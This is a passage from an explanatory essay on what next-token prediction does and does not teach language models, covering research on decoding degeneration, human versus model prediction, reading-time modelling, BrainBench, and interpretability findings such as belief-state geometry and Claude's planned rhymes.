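These figures are upper bounds on how well any test of this kind can do, and a bound of 1 allows any result. A model whose excess loss sounds small could therefore still make obvious mistakes within a few sentences. To look up a real model in the table, we would also need to know the entropy of ordinary prose.

Cao and Vempala's main theorem avoids this difficulty by using the test to improve the model. Suppose again that a test flags 60% of the model's 50-token passages and 10% of the real ones. We multiply the probability of every flagged passage by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The test now flags only 48% of the model's passages. Most real passages become more probable, and the average loss on real text falls by about 0.22 nats per passage. In general, a test with advantage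 a can reduce the loss by at least a²/4k nats per token.

A somewhat larger network could contain both the original model and the test, and make this correction itself. So if the best larger network has almost the same loss as the original, no small test can have had much advantage. Developers can train networks of increasing size until the loss almost stops falling, without knowing what the test is. Cao and Vempala prove that if the starting size is chosen at random from a suitable range, trying two sizes is enough with at least 90% probability. The size needed depends on the test and its window but not on the length of the document.

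The theorem covers only recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each size. The resulting network may also need time that grows exponentially with the window, which seems unavoidable for texts such as the factoring pages.

In the test, the model always continues text that a real author wrote, however far into the document it starts. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the model's tenth paragraph will be good if the model also wrote the first nine.

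### A good predictor that writes noise

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) use an example in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* to show how large this gap can be. Their example is about images, and they credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre, but it also works for text.

A model can predict text almost as well as a good language model even though 99% of the documents it writes are noise. One example is a model that, before each document, uses the good model with a probability of 1% and a program that produces random tokens with a probability of 99%. This combined model gives every real document at least 1% of the probability that the good model does, so its log loss is higher by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats per document. For a document of 1,000 tokens, this is less than 0.005 nats per token.

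The combined model predicts well because real text quickly shows which of its two parts to use. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the good model gives each real token a probability of about 1 in 20, while the random program gives it 1 in 50,000. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of the random program. They shift to about 25 to 1 in favour of the good model after one real token, and to about 63,000 to 1 after two. From the third token on, the combined model's predictions are almost the same as the good model's.

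When the model writes from scratch, its first token is usually random, which is strong evidence for the random program, so the model continues with more random tokens. Cao and Vempala's tests would detect almost nothing wrong with the model, because nearly all their passages follow a stretch of real text. A user who typed a sentence as a prompt would also get a good continuation.

The example shows that a low loss on real text does not guarantee good writing, although nobody would build this model on purpose, and further training would slowly remove the noise because that lowers the loss. Theis and colleagues add that replacing the noise with memorised training examples would give convincing samples at almost the same loss, so good samples don't show that the underlying predictor is good either.

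### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

Even an exact predictor can go wrong when it treats its own output as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

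The model correctly gives each box a probability of one half. Once it reads that the expert opened box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. But if we let the model choose, it picks a box at random and still predicts a prize with certainty. The expert's choice in the records was evidence of where the prize was, but the model's own choice is not, so the right prediction after it is 50%.

The same thing can happen with two authors. Suppose half the web pages about old village churches are by Ann, who looks up the year each church was built, always gets it right, and adds "according to the parish register". The other half are by Bob, who writes that the year is unknown. A model trained on these pages then writes about a church for which ten years are equally likely. Half the time it draws a year, such as 1742. Only Ann gives years in the training text, so the model continues with "according to the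 parish register", even though its year has only a one in ten chance of being right.

The error comes from missing information about the year, not from poor imitation. The model writes "1742, according to the parish register" exactly as often as Ann would, averaged over all the churches she might be describing. A judge who sees only the text can't detect the error, and predicting the text better would not fix it unless the model also had information about the year.

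Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's own actions as interventions. The model learns from the consequences of its actions but does not take the choice itself as evidence about what was already true. They compare this to how the brain sends its sensory system a copy of each movement command, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. They also show how to train a model to make the distinction. The problem is smaller when the text already contains what the author knew, since the model does not have to guess if, for example, the prompt includes the parish register.

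### Tasks that next-token training fails to teach

The discussion so far has been about models that predict text well but may write badly. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes an easy task on which training never produces a good predictor.

The model gets a map of numbered points in which several paths lead outwards from a central point. The map is written as a shuffled list of links between points, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given goal. It could do this by following the links from the goal back to the centre, then writing the points in reverse order.

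During training, however, the model sees the correct path up to the point it has to predict. Once it has the first step, it can find each later point by looking up the next link, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. With this cheat, only the first step requires the model to find the path. The model gets little useful feedback on that step, because a method that is partly right usually does no better than a guess.

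The researchers trained two transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new maps they chose the right path about as often as random guessing would, or about one time in five when there were five paths. When given a wrong first step, they followed the wrong path to its end almost every time.

A model that guesses among five paths has a loss of about 2.3 bits on the first step and none afterwards. Its average loss over a long path is small, even though four out of five of its answers are wrong.

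When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch learned the task. As with the factoring pages, the difficulty depends on the order of the text. But a program can quickly solve the maps in either order, so the difficulty here comes from the training, not from the amount of computation needed.

They also replaced the correct path in the input with meaningless placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict every point from the map alone. This worked on some of the easier maps, but in most cases the model could not fit even the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this method did not work consistently, but cites it as further evidence that the usual training causes the failure.

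The result does not show that language models cannot plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that their training text contains no working before the answer, and that other research has found hard tasks to be learnable when the training text includes working. A model that first writes the path backwards as working can then copy it out forwards. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) cites a study of a six-billion-parameter model whose internal activity could be used to predict two or three tokens ahead. Ordinary next-token training had therefore led the model to prepare for more than the next token.

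A sequel, *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), studies tasks with many correct answers. One task is based on the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The answer comes last, but the riddle's writer has to think of it first. In the simplified version, a model learns from groups of three symbols, two "siblings" followed by their "parent", and has to produce new groups that follow the same hidden family tree. Its score is the share of its output that is valid, new and not a repeat.

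Models trained to predict the next token scored lower on this measure than models trained to predict several tokens together, and they copied more from the training examples. The failure is milder than on the maps because the models do learn the task, though less efficiently. But it occurs even when the model has to plan just two tokens ahead, and for some of the tasks, no reordering of the tokens makes next-token prediction easy.

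Nagarajan and colleagues also tried putting a random string in front of each training example. When the trained model generated text, new random strings produced varied output even under greedy decoding, and the results were about as good as those of temperature sampling, or sometimes better. They suggest that the random string lets the model settle on one idea before it starts. Without the string, the model has to give probabilities for the first token that allow for every idea it might use. In the game of 20 questions, such a string could serve as the secret object.

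Developers have begun to use some of the alternatives. Wyatt and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, as one that predicts several tokens at once. They list Google's Gemini Diffusion as one that refines a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing from left to right.

### Why the most probable text reads badly

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a language model's most probable text is not its best, even though a good predictor gives good text a high probability. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages with each of several methods. One method, beam search, looks for a probable text by keeping several promising beginnings at each step.

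| Source of text | Perplexity according to GPT-2 | Passages stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text to which GPT-2 assigned far higher probability than it did to human writing. Much of that text repeated the same phrase over and over, and each repetition made the next one more probable.

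The reason is partly mathematical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but we would almost never see it. A typical sequence has about 60 heads and 40 tails. Each such sequence is much less probable than 100 heads, but there are vastly more of them. Always choosing the most probable flip therefore gives an untypical sequence, even if the predictor's probabilities are exact. Holtzman and colleagues add that people avoid stating the obvious, so they keep using less probable words that carry more information.

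The figure for plain sampling shows a different problem. For an exact predictor, its own samples and human text would be equally predictable on average, but GPT-2's samples were much less predictable to it than human text was. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to an inexact model drawing odd tokens too often, each of which leaves it with strange text to continue.

Nucleus sampling, their solution, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total and discards the rest. In the "So long and thanks for" example, a total of 0.9 would keep "all", "the" and "your", which add up to 0.92, and drop "that". It then rescales the remaining probabilities to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that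 every token drawn is one a real author might have used. In LeCun's terms, this lowers e without further training.

Discarding tokens also makes the system a worse predictor. Real authors sometimes use the discarded tokens, which now have zero probability, so the system's log loss on real text is infinite. Nucleus sampling still scored higher than plain sampling, 0.97 to 0.67, on a combined measure of quality and variety based partly on human ratings. To calculate the score, Holtzman and colleagues had to mix some of the original probabilities back in, because the zeros would otherwise have reduced it to nearly nothing.

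Researchers have proposed several causes for the loops. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that a model's top prediction repeated one of the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the real next word did so 49% of the time. Some of this gap would remain even with an exact predictor, because the most probable token is not a typical one. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) finds that the amount of repetition in the training text significantly influences looping.

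GPT-2 is a weak model by current standards. As predictors improve, they should give less probability to tokens that no author would use, which makes plain sampling safer. Current assistants also rarely get stuck in loops, even at low temperatures, but their developers have trained them on more than prediction, so better prediction may not be the reason.

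## Do models predict text better than people do?

GPT-2 and other models of its time wrote much worse than people do, but they already predicted the next token of someone else's text better than people do. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models in two online games.

### Guessing the next token

In the first game, 60 players read passages from web pages one token at a time. They typed the token they thought most likely to come next before the website showed them the right one. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. On the same text, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, got 56% right. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player.

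The players didn't know how a model splits words into tokens, which probably lowered their scores. Counting only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, shrank the gap between people and models considerably. This filter also removed many rare names, which models predict well, so the players' unfamiliarity with tokens may not explain the whole change.

The players may also have scored poorly because they lacked practice. We compare chess programs with people who have trained for years, but nobody trains for years to guess tokens. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each and scored between 26% and 32%, no better than the rest, but that many guesses took only about five hours, which is very little practice. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that some people might eventually beat models such as GPT-2-small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat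 much larger ones.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, used whole words, which makes the task more natural. They divided the transcript of a half-hour podcast into six parts and had 50 people guess every word of each part. The average participant was right 28% of the time, and GPT-2's first choice was right 36% of the time. The 28% is the average of individual scores, though Shlegeris and colleagues describe it as the score of an ensemble of 50 people. If we take the most common guess as the group's answer, the group was right on about 37% of the words, roughly the same as GPT-2. Pooling helps because wrong guesses are spread across many different words. If 40% of people guess the right word and the rest all guess different words, the average score on that word is 40%, but the group gets it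 right.

The participants also saw at most ten words at a time, whereas GPT-2 could use up to 1,024 tokens. GPT-2 therefore had an advantage over individuals in this experiment, but not over the group.

People may also predict more than they can report. Goldstein and colleagues recorded signals from electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients who listened to the same podcast without being told to predict anything. The signals contained information about the next word several hundred milliseconds before it began. This is good evidence that people predict words spontaneously, as Kulveit assumes when comparing brains with networks. It doesn't show whether their unspoken predictions are more accurate than the guesses they report.

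### Estimating people's perplexity

First guesses are not enough to calculate log loss, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In the second game, Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed players the beginning of a web page and two candidates for the next token, one of which was correct, and asked how likely the first candidate was to be correct.

Enough of these comparisons determine the probability that a player gives to the right token. Suppose only three tokens are possible and the right one is "all". If a player considers "the" half as likely as "all" and "your" a quarter as likely, the player's probability for "all" is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%, which is a loss of 0.81 bits. In general:

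probability of the right token = 1 / (sum of every token's likelihood relative to the right one)

Covering the full vocabulary would take about 50,000 questions for each position in the text, so the researchers instead sampled about ten alternatives from GPT-2-small. Most of the sampled tokens are plausible ones, which make up most of the sum. The calculation gives more weight to answers about unlikely tokens because they are sampled less often.

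Because GPT-2 picks the alternatives, a player who thinks its choices are as plausible as real text should answer 50% whatever the two tokens are. To avoid this, the researchers weighted the points so that players would do best by reporting their own relative probabilities of the two tokens.

Fifty-four people made a total of 1,640 comparisons, and the researchers treated the answers as if they came from one person. The estimated perplexity for people was higher than that of GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters.

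The size of the gap is uncertain. With only a few alternatives for each position, the method tends to underestimate any predictor's perplexity. The answer scale has the opposite effect, because players could not answer above 99%. If a player answers 99% for the right token against each of 1,000 absurd alternatives, the formula above gives that token a probability of only 9%. Shlegeris and colleagues think that the high estimate for people partly reflects difficulty with percentages rather than with language.

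Shannon's guessing game avoids this problem because players never have to state a percentage. In their Ukrainian version, Lavreniuk and colleagues also tested language models on the players' sentences, which came from news articles published after the models' training data ended. Their figure of 1.2 bits per character for people comes from the best 35% of sessions, and it rises to 1.83 bits when the other sessions are included. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 had lower losses than even the better players, at 0.72 bits per character for the 27-billion-parameter version and 0.98 for the 1-billion-parameter version.

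The comparison still isn't quite fair to people, because the 1.2-bit figure is calculated as if they were equally sure of every first guess. If players knew which guesses were likely to be right, their loss could be as low as 0.60 bits with the same guess counts. Scheibner and colleagues found a similar overlap in English, where the models' loss with 100 characters of context fell within Shannon's bounds. Keeping only the best 10% of the Ukrainian sessions would reduce the human figure to 0.33 bits, but this favours lucky sessions, and some participants reported that they could look the sentences up online.

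The evidence that models predict better is therefore strong for first guesses and weaker for log loss, though both favor the models. Shlegeris and colleagues also explain how a model can predict better than people and still write worse. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, but a predictor has to use every clue about which continuation this author chose. If a page contains a date in the British style, a writer could spell the next word "colour" or "color" and still be coherent. A predictor that uses the date to raise "colour" from 50% to 95% cuts its loss on that word from 1 bit to 0.07. Many small gains like this lower the loss without improving the model's own writing. Losing track of an argument ruins an essay but may affect the prediction of only a few tokens.

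### When better prediction stops matching readers

Researchers who study reading call the log loss on a single word its surprisal. People read unexpected words more slowly, so if a model's probabilities match readers' expectations, surprisal should help predict how long readers spend on each word.

For years, models that predicted text better also gave better estimates of reading times. From about 2022, studies of more powerful models found the opposite. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, reproduced both trends with a wide range of models. As the models got better at prediction, their estimates of reading times first improved and then got worse, both in data where people pressed a key to reveal each word and in eye-tracking data. Oh and Linzen attribute the decline to the models' long-term and short-term memory.

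Their main example of long-term memory is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 90%, and a reader who doesn't know the answer gives it 1%. The word's surprisal is then 0.15 bits for the model and 6.6 bits for the reader, who slows down at a word that the model predicted well. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also retain a much larger share of their text than people do.

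Short-term memory helps predict text that repeats itself. If a passage mentions onions and returns to them thousands of words later, a transformer can look up the earlier mention and predict the word. When researchers repeated whole passages, models gave the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People predicted them less accurately and did not speed up as much as perfect memory would have allowed.

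A better memory may also explain why models have little trouble with sentences such as "The old man the boat". Readers usually take "the old man" to be a person and have to reread when they find that "man" is the verb. Models show only mild surprise, possibly because they can keep both readings open. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports this difference between readers and models across models of different sizes and designs, though its title indicates that a neural language model can be made to fit the human pattern.

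Oh and Linzen cite several results to support their explanation. The mismatch is especially large for proper names and grows with model size. Models trained on less text fit reading times better, and so do models with restricted access to earlier words. Raising the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even, also improves the fit. Oh and Linzen call this evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. They propose measuring what each reader knows and comparing it with that person's reading times.

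*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) converts the activity at intermediate layers into next-word probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. Surprisal from one of these earlier layers usually fits human reading better than surprisal from the last layer. A large model may therefore compute predictions like a reader's in its earlier layers and more accurate ones later, although a good fit to reading times does not show that it computes them as a reader does.

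### Predicting what readers would guess

Predicting an author's words is different from predicting a reader's guesses about them. Elvis's biographer knows where Elvis was born, so an exact predictor of biographies gives "Tupelo" nearly all the probability. An exact predictor of readers' guesses would give a good share to other cities, since many readers don't know the answer.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) tested how well models match people's guesses at the next word. It used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with at least 100 answers from people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". Larger models generally matched the ranking of people's answers better, whereas the recent trend is for larger models to predict reading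 times worse. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that larger models rely more on meaning and less on which words often occur together. This helps them match deliberate guesses, but how often words occur together still affects how quickly people recognise a word. The largest model tested had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for larger current models.

Even that model typically assigned a probability of only about 25% to an answer that three quarters of people gave.

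Guesses are also an imperfect record of what people expect as they read. According to *Language models outperform cloze predictability in a cognitive model of reading*, simulated eye movements are closer to real ones when the simulation uses a model's word probabilities instead of pooled human guesses. One likely reason is that guesses can't measure small probabilities. A set of 100 answers will usually include neither a word with a probability of one in a thousand nor a word with a probability of one in a million.

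Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, trained models to reproduce the spread of people's guesses. Their data had about 40 guesses for each of 2,687 beginnings, taken from 55 passages. They measured the statistical distance between the model's answers and people's, where 0 is a perfect match. Two random halves of the human guesses differ by 0.443, so a model could not be expected to score much lower.

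| Further training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The words the authors wrote | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All the guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |

Training on the authors' words made almost no difference, while training on readers' most common guess helped a great deal. Both provided only one word for each beginning, so the improvement did not come just from having more examples. This fits the view that matching authors and matching readers are different tasks. Learning to match readers also made the Mistral model worse at factual questions with one right answer.

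### Predicting the results of experiments

The comparisons so far test knowledge of the world together with spelling, names and turns of phrase. Yudkowsky's example of predicting a paper's results from its methods is more demanding. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test close to this.

The researchers took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists rewrote each one to change the result, for instance from an increase to a decrease, but kept the background and methods the same. Human experts saw both versions and chose the one they thought was real. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as each model's choice, so the models did not have to write an answer.

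The models averaged 81.4% and the 171 experts averaged 63.4%, while guessing would give 50%. Restricting the human answers to the 20% with the highest self-rated expertise on each item raised the experts' score only to 66.2%. Base models did better than versions trained further for conversation.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in draft. A small model that the researchers trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test items, also beat the experts. The models' scores fell sharply when they were given the altered sentences without the rest of the abstract, so they were not relying only on the wording of the results.

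We can convert these scores into a rough log loss by assuming that each predictor's confidence always equals its average accuracy. A coin toss has a loss of 1 bit per abstract, the experts 0.95 bits and the models 0.69. The models removed about a third of the uncertainty and the experts about a twentieth. Some of the remaining uncertainty may be impossible to remove because experiments are noisy.

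This supports Yudkowsky's claim that learning to predict papers can teach a network something about results that experts don't know. But choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than producing the right result from the methods. The perplexity also covers the sentences after the result, so a model can score well by picking the version that is more internally consistent.

A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), strengthens this doubt by reporting that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. Such a model reads the conclusion first and the methods last, so it never forecasts the result from the methods. The chain rule implies that an exact predictor would give an abstract the same total probability in either direction. BrainBench therefore seems to measure how well a model can match methods with results, which is useful for forecasting but different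 from it.

The models do not seem to have copied the experts' judgement. An abstract's difficulty for a model had a correlation of only 0.15 with its difficulty for people, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Luo and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that step-by-step reasoning would not help, because the answer depends on many weak signals spread across the literature. If they are right, then in Christiano's terms the model thinks "in order to" predict scientists, not "via" predicting their reasoning.

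AI systems have also done well at forecasting events. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). But a forecasting agent can search the news, write out long reasoning and average many separate forecasts, and its developers may have rewarded it for accurate answers. A base model predicting the next word of a news story has only the earlier text and what it learned in training. The contest is evidence of what people can build with language models, but it provides little evidence about next-token prediction by itself.

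### Predictor or imitator?

Yudkowsky was responding to engineers who thought that training on human text could not take a model past human ability. Fairly small models have already outperformed the people in these experiments at predicting text, which is the task the models were trained on. But those models were poor writers, so a superhuman prediction score is not a sign of superhuman general intelligence. Since GPT-2 predicts text better than people do but writes worse, neither task can serve as a measure of the other.

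The results count against describing a base model as an imitator of human readers, but not against describing it as an imitator of authors. The model uses facts that readers don't know and earlier words that they have forgotten, and it assigns different probabilities to the possible next words. A perfect imitator of authors, meaning one whose text has the same distribution as theirs, would also be a perfect predictor of their text, and no reader could do better on average. A model needs information about Tupelo to continue Elvis's biography as the biographer would, but it should often name the wrong city when continuing a quiz answer by somebody who has never heard of Tupelo, even if it could produce the right one.

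## What a trained predictor computes inside, and whether it shares its authors' limits

Two networks can make the same predictions by different methods. To find out which method a network uses, researchers read its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and sometimes change them to see how the output changes. Their results bear on Christiano's question of whether a model does its useful thinking in order to predict people's words or by predicting them. They also help explain when a model repeats or avoids the mistakes in its training text.

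### The fox and the mouse

The factoring pages are hard to predict because of the computation involved. Prediction can also take more memory than writing. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) ask whether predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s takes more memory than producing it. They illustrate the two tasks with a mouse running from a fox, where the mouse has to produce a path and the fox has to predict it.

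Suppose each symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s matches the one before it 60% of the time. A predictor has to store the last symbol, which takes one bit because 0 and 1 are equally common.

A program that writes the sequence can use less memory. In its normal mode it writes 0 with a probability of 60% and 1 with a probability of 40%. In its other mode it always writes 1. After a 0 it uses the normal mode, and after a 1 it uses the other mode one time in three. The probability that another 1 follows a 1 is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 60%, as required. The program spends only a sixth of its time in the second mode, so recording the mode takes 0.65 bits on average. A single program still needs a full bit to store its mode, and the saving appears only if we store the modes of many such programs together in compressed form.

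The memory gap between the writer and an exact predictor is widest when the sequence is almost random. If symbols repeat 51% of the time, the writer needs 0.14 bits of memory, while the predictor still needs a full bit. But remembering that bit lowers the predictor's loss by only 0.0003 bits per symbol, so a network with limited resources would probably do better to use its memory for something else.

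### Inferring the state of a hidden source

The difference is easier to see when the source has a hidden state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that writes 0, then 1, then a random symbol, in a repeating cycle. The program only has to store which of the three positions it has reached. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to infer the position, and until the position is certain, the observer's belief assigns a probability to each of the three.

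| Symbols read so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random symbol | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 67% |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The program has three states, but the observer can pass through seven different beliefs about which state it is in. The observer is certain of the state after at most three symbols, though with many other sources an observer never becomes certain. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) report in *Divergent Predictive States* that even simple sources with finitely many hidden states typically require an optimal predictor to distinguish infinitely many beliefs.

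A language model that writes by plain sampling keeps no hidden state from one token to the next, so it must predict even its own text as an observer would.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about the source's current hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. For this source, the correct beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear formula to turn the 64 activations in the network's last layer into the correct belief, and the resulting points reproduced the fractal. The formula also worked on inputs not used to fit it. When they paired the activations with the wrong beliefs, the pattern disappeared.

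The table shows why training on the next token can teach a network about later ones. After "10" and after "01", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the symbol after that must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A network that treated the two beginnings as the same would predict the next symbol just as well, but it could get the following one wrong.

A transformer can reread the whole text at every step, so it could in principle discard information it does not yet need and work it out again later. Shai and colleagues tested whether one does this, using a source that writes two random bits and then a third bit showing whether they differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the source's state, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between beliefs (R²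 = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts poorly (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information it did not yet need. The researchers could recover it only by combining all the layers, because the last layer no longer held all of it.

### Readable beliefs and beliefs the network uses

These networks dealt with at most five hidden states and three symbols. Ordinary text would require beliefs with far more dimensions than a network has room for, so a real model must simplify them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, shows one way this can happen. They ran five sources in parallel and combined their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. A belief about every combination of hidden states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers,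 while five separate beliefs take only 10. The trained network used about 11 dimensions.

The researchers then added noise so that tracking the five sources separately would lose some accuracy. Early in training, the network still used about ten dimensions, and at higher noise levels it used more as training continued. Networks may therefore start with an approximation that needs fewer dimensions, even where a more exact method would lower the loss.

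Reading a belief from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested this on 12 language models already trained on ordinary text, with up to eight billion parameters. They gave the models long sequences from hidden sources that the models had to learn from the prompt alone. As the sequences got longer, the models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones. In one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, a linear formula again recovered the fractal, though with visible noise.

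The researchers then replaced part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from a different sequence and checked whether the prediction changed to match. In the earliest layers, the correct belief was readable, but replacing it had no effect on the prediction when the source required long memory. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also readable, but replacing even the whole internal state at one position did not change the prediction as expected. Among the methods they compared, the one that best accounted for Qwen's predictions uses a limited window of recent symbols. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models use approximations of this kind even where combining evidence from further back would give a lower loss.

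These experiments fit the "in order to" reading. The source never has to infer its own state, so the network cannot have learned that inference by copying the source. But none of these sources reasons, so the experiments leave open how a network predicts an author who does. They are also evidence against picturing a trained model as an ideal observer.

### Is next-token training short-sighted?

The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates questions that people often confuse. One is whether the network computes anything about later text when it predicts the next token. Doing so can help, because predicting a chess player's next move may require working out the opponent's reply. Another is whether training ever sacrifices accuracy on the next token for accuracy on later ones. According to the essay, it does, because computations at later positions in a transformer use the results of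 earlier ones, so training adjusts the earlier computations to help with all the predictions that depend on them.

In the essay's example, a text mentions the Eiffel Tower. The next word is probably "is", which the network can predict without knowing where the tower stands. But researchers have found that models retrieve facts like this when the name first appears, before any question about them.

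The essay's author and colleagues also trained four transformers in which they blocked this effect, so that training could not adjust earlier computations to improve later predictions. Compared with four ordinary models, the loss in performance was minimal at 117 million parameters and grew with model size, up to 1.5 billion. The essay calls these experiments preliminary and gives no figures.

Janus argued that training doesn't reward a network for making the text easier to predict, and a commenter on the essay gives an example. Suppose a text gives one Fibonacci number and then the next, and the part of the network that predicts the second number can't calculate it alone. The part that predicts the first number could help by adding a clue to its output, such as writing 55.0000000000034 instead of 55, where the last digits give the preceding Fibonacci number, 34. Training would not teach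 this, because the second part receives the real text, 55, whatever the first part predicted. The extra digits would only increase the loss on the first number. This argument weakens if the training text includes the model's own earlier writing.

### Planned rhymes and line breaks

Two 2025 Anthropic studies looked for preparation of this kind in Claude. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Claude's second line ended with "rabbit", and activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" was already present before Claude wrote the line's first word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added activity for "green", the line ended with "green". The earlier activity therefore affected the whole line and didn't merely correlate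 with its ending.

Guessing the rhyme early helps a network predict the rest of the line. If a poet has probably settled on "rabbit", for example, words such as "starving" become more likely before it. Poets also often choose the rhyme before they write the line, so Claude's method resembles theirs. This fits the "via" reading, but a network could learn the same method just because it helps predict couplets. The study shows that a system that outputs one token at a time can prepare several words ahead, even though next-token training failed on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path maps. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training as well, so the study does not show that prediction alone taught it to plan.

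The other study looked at how Claude predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. This is an ordinary next-token task, but it also requires guessing the word after the break. If five characters remain on the line, "cat" fits but "elephant" does not. If a network gives a total probability of 60% to words too long for the space, it should also give the line break 60%.

To predict a line break, Claude has to compare its position in the line with the line's usual length. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander explains that it stores these quantities on a six-dimensional helix because a single number would not be precise enough and a separate dimension for each of 100 positions would be wasteful. Helices also let the network compare two quantities by rotating one curve against the other.

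This is much better evidence for the "in order to" reading than the rhymes are. Most people who wrote such text never counted characters, because their software broke the lines for them. The network had to learn its own method for reproducing the software's line breaks.

### Estimating how well a player plays

In Yudkowsky's examples, a predictor often has to estimate who is writing. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found such an estimate inside a small network. Karvonen trained two transformers only to predict the next character in 16 million games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves. The networks received no information about the rules or the players' ratings. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

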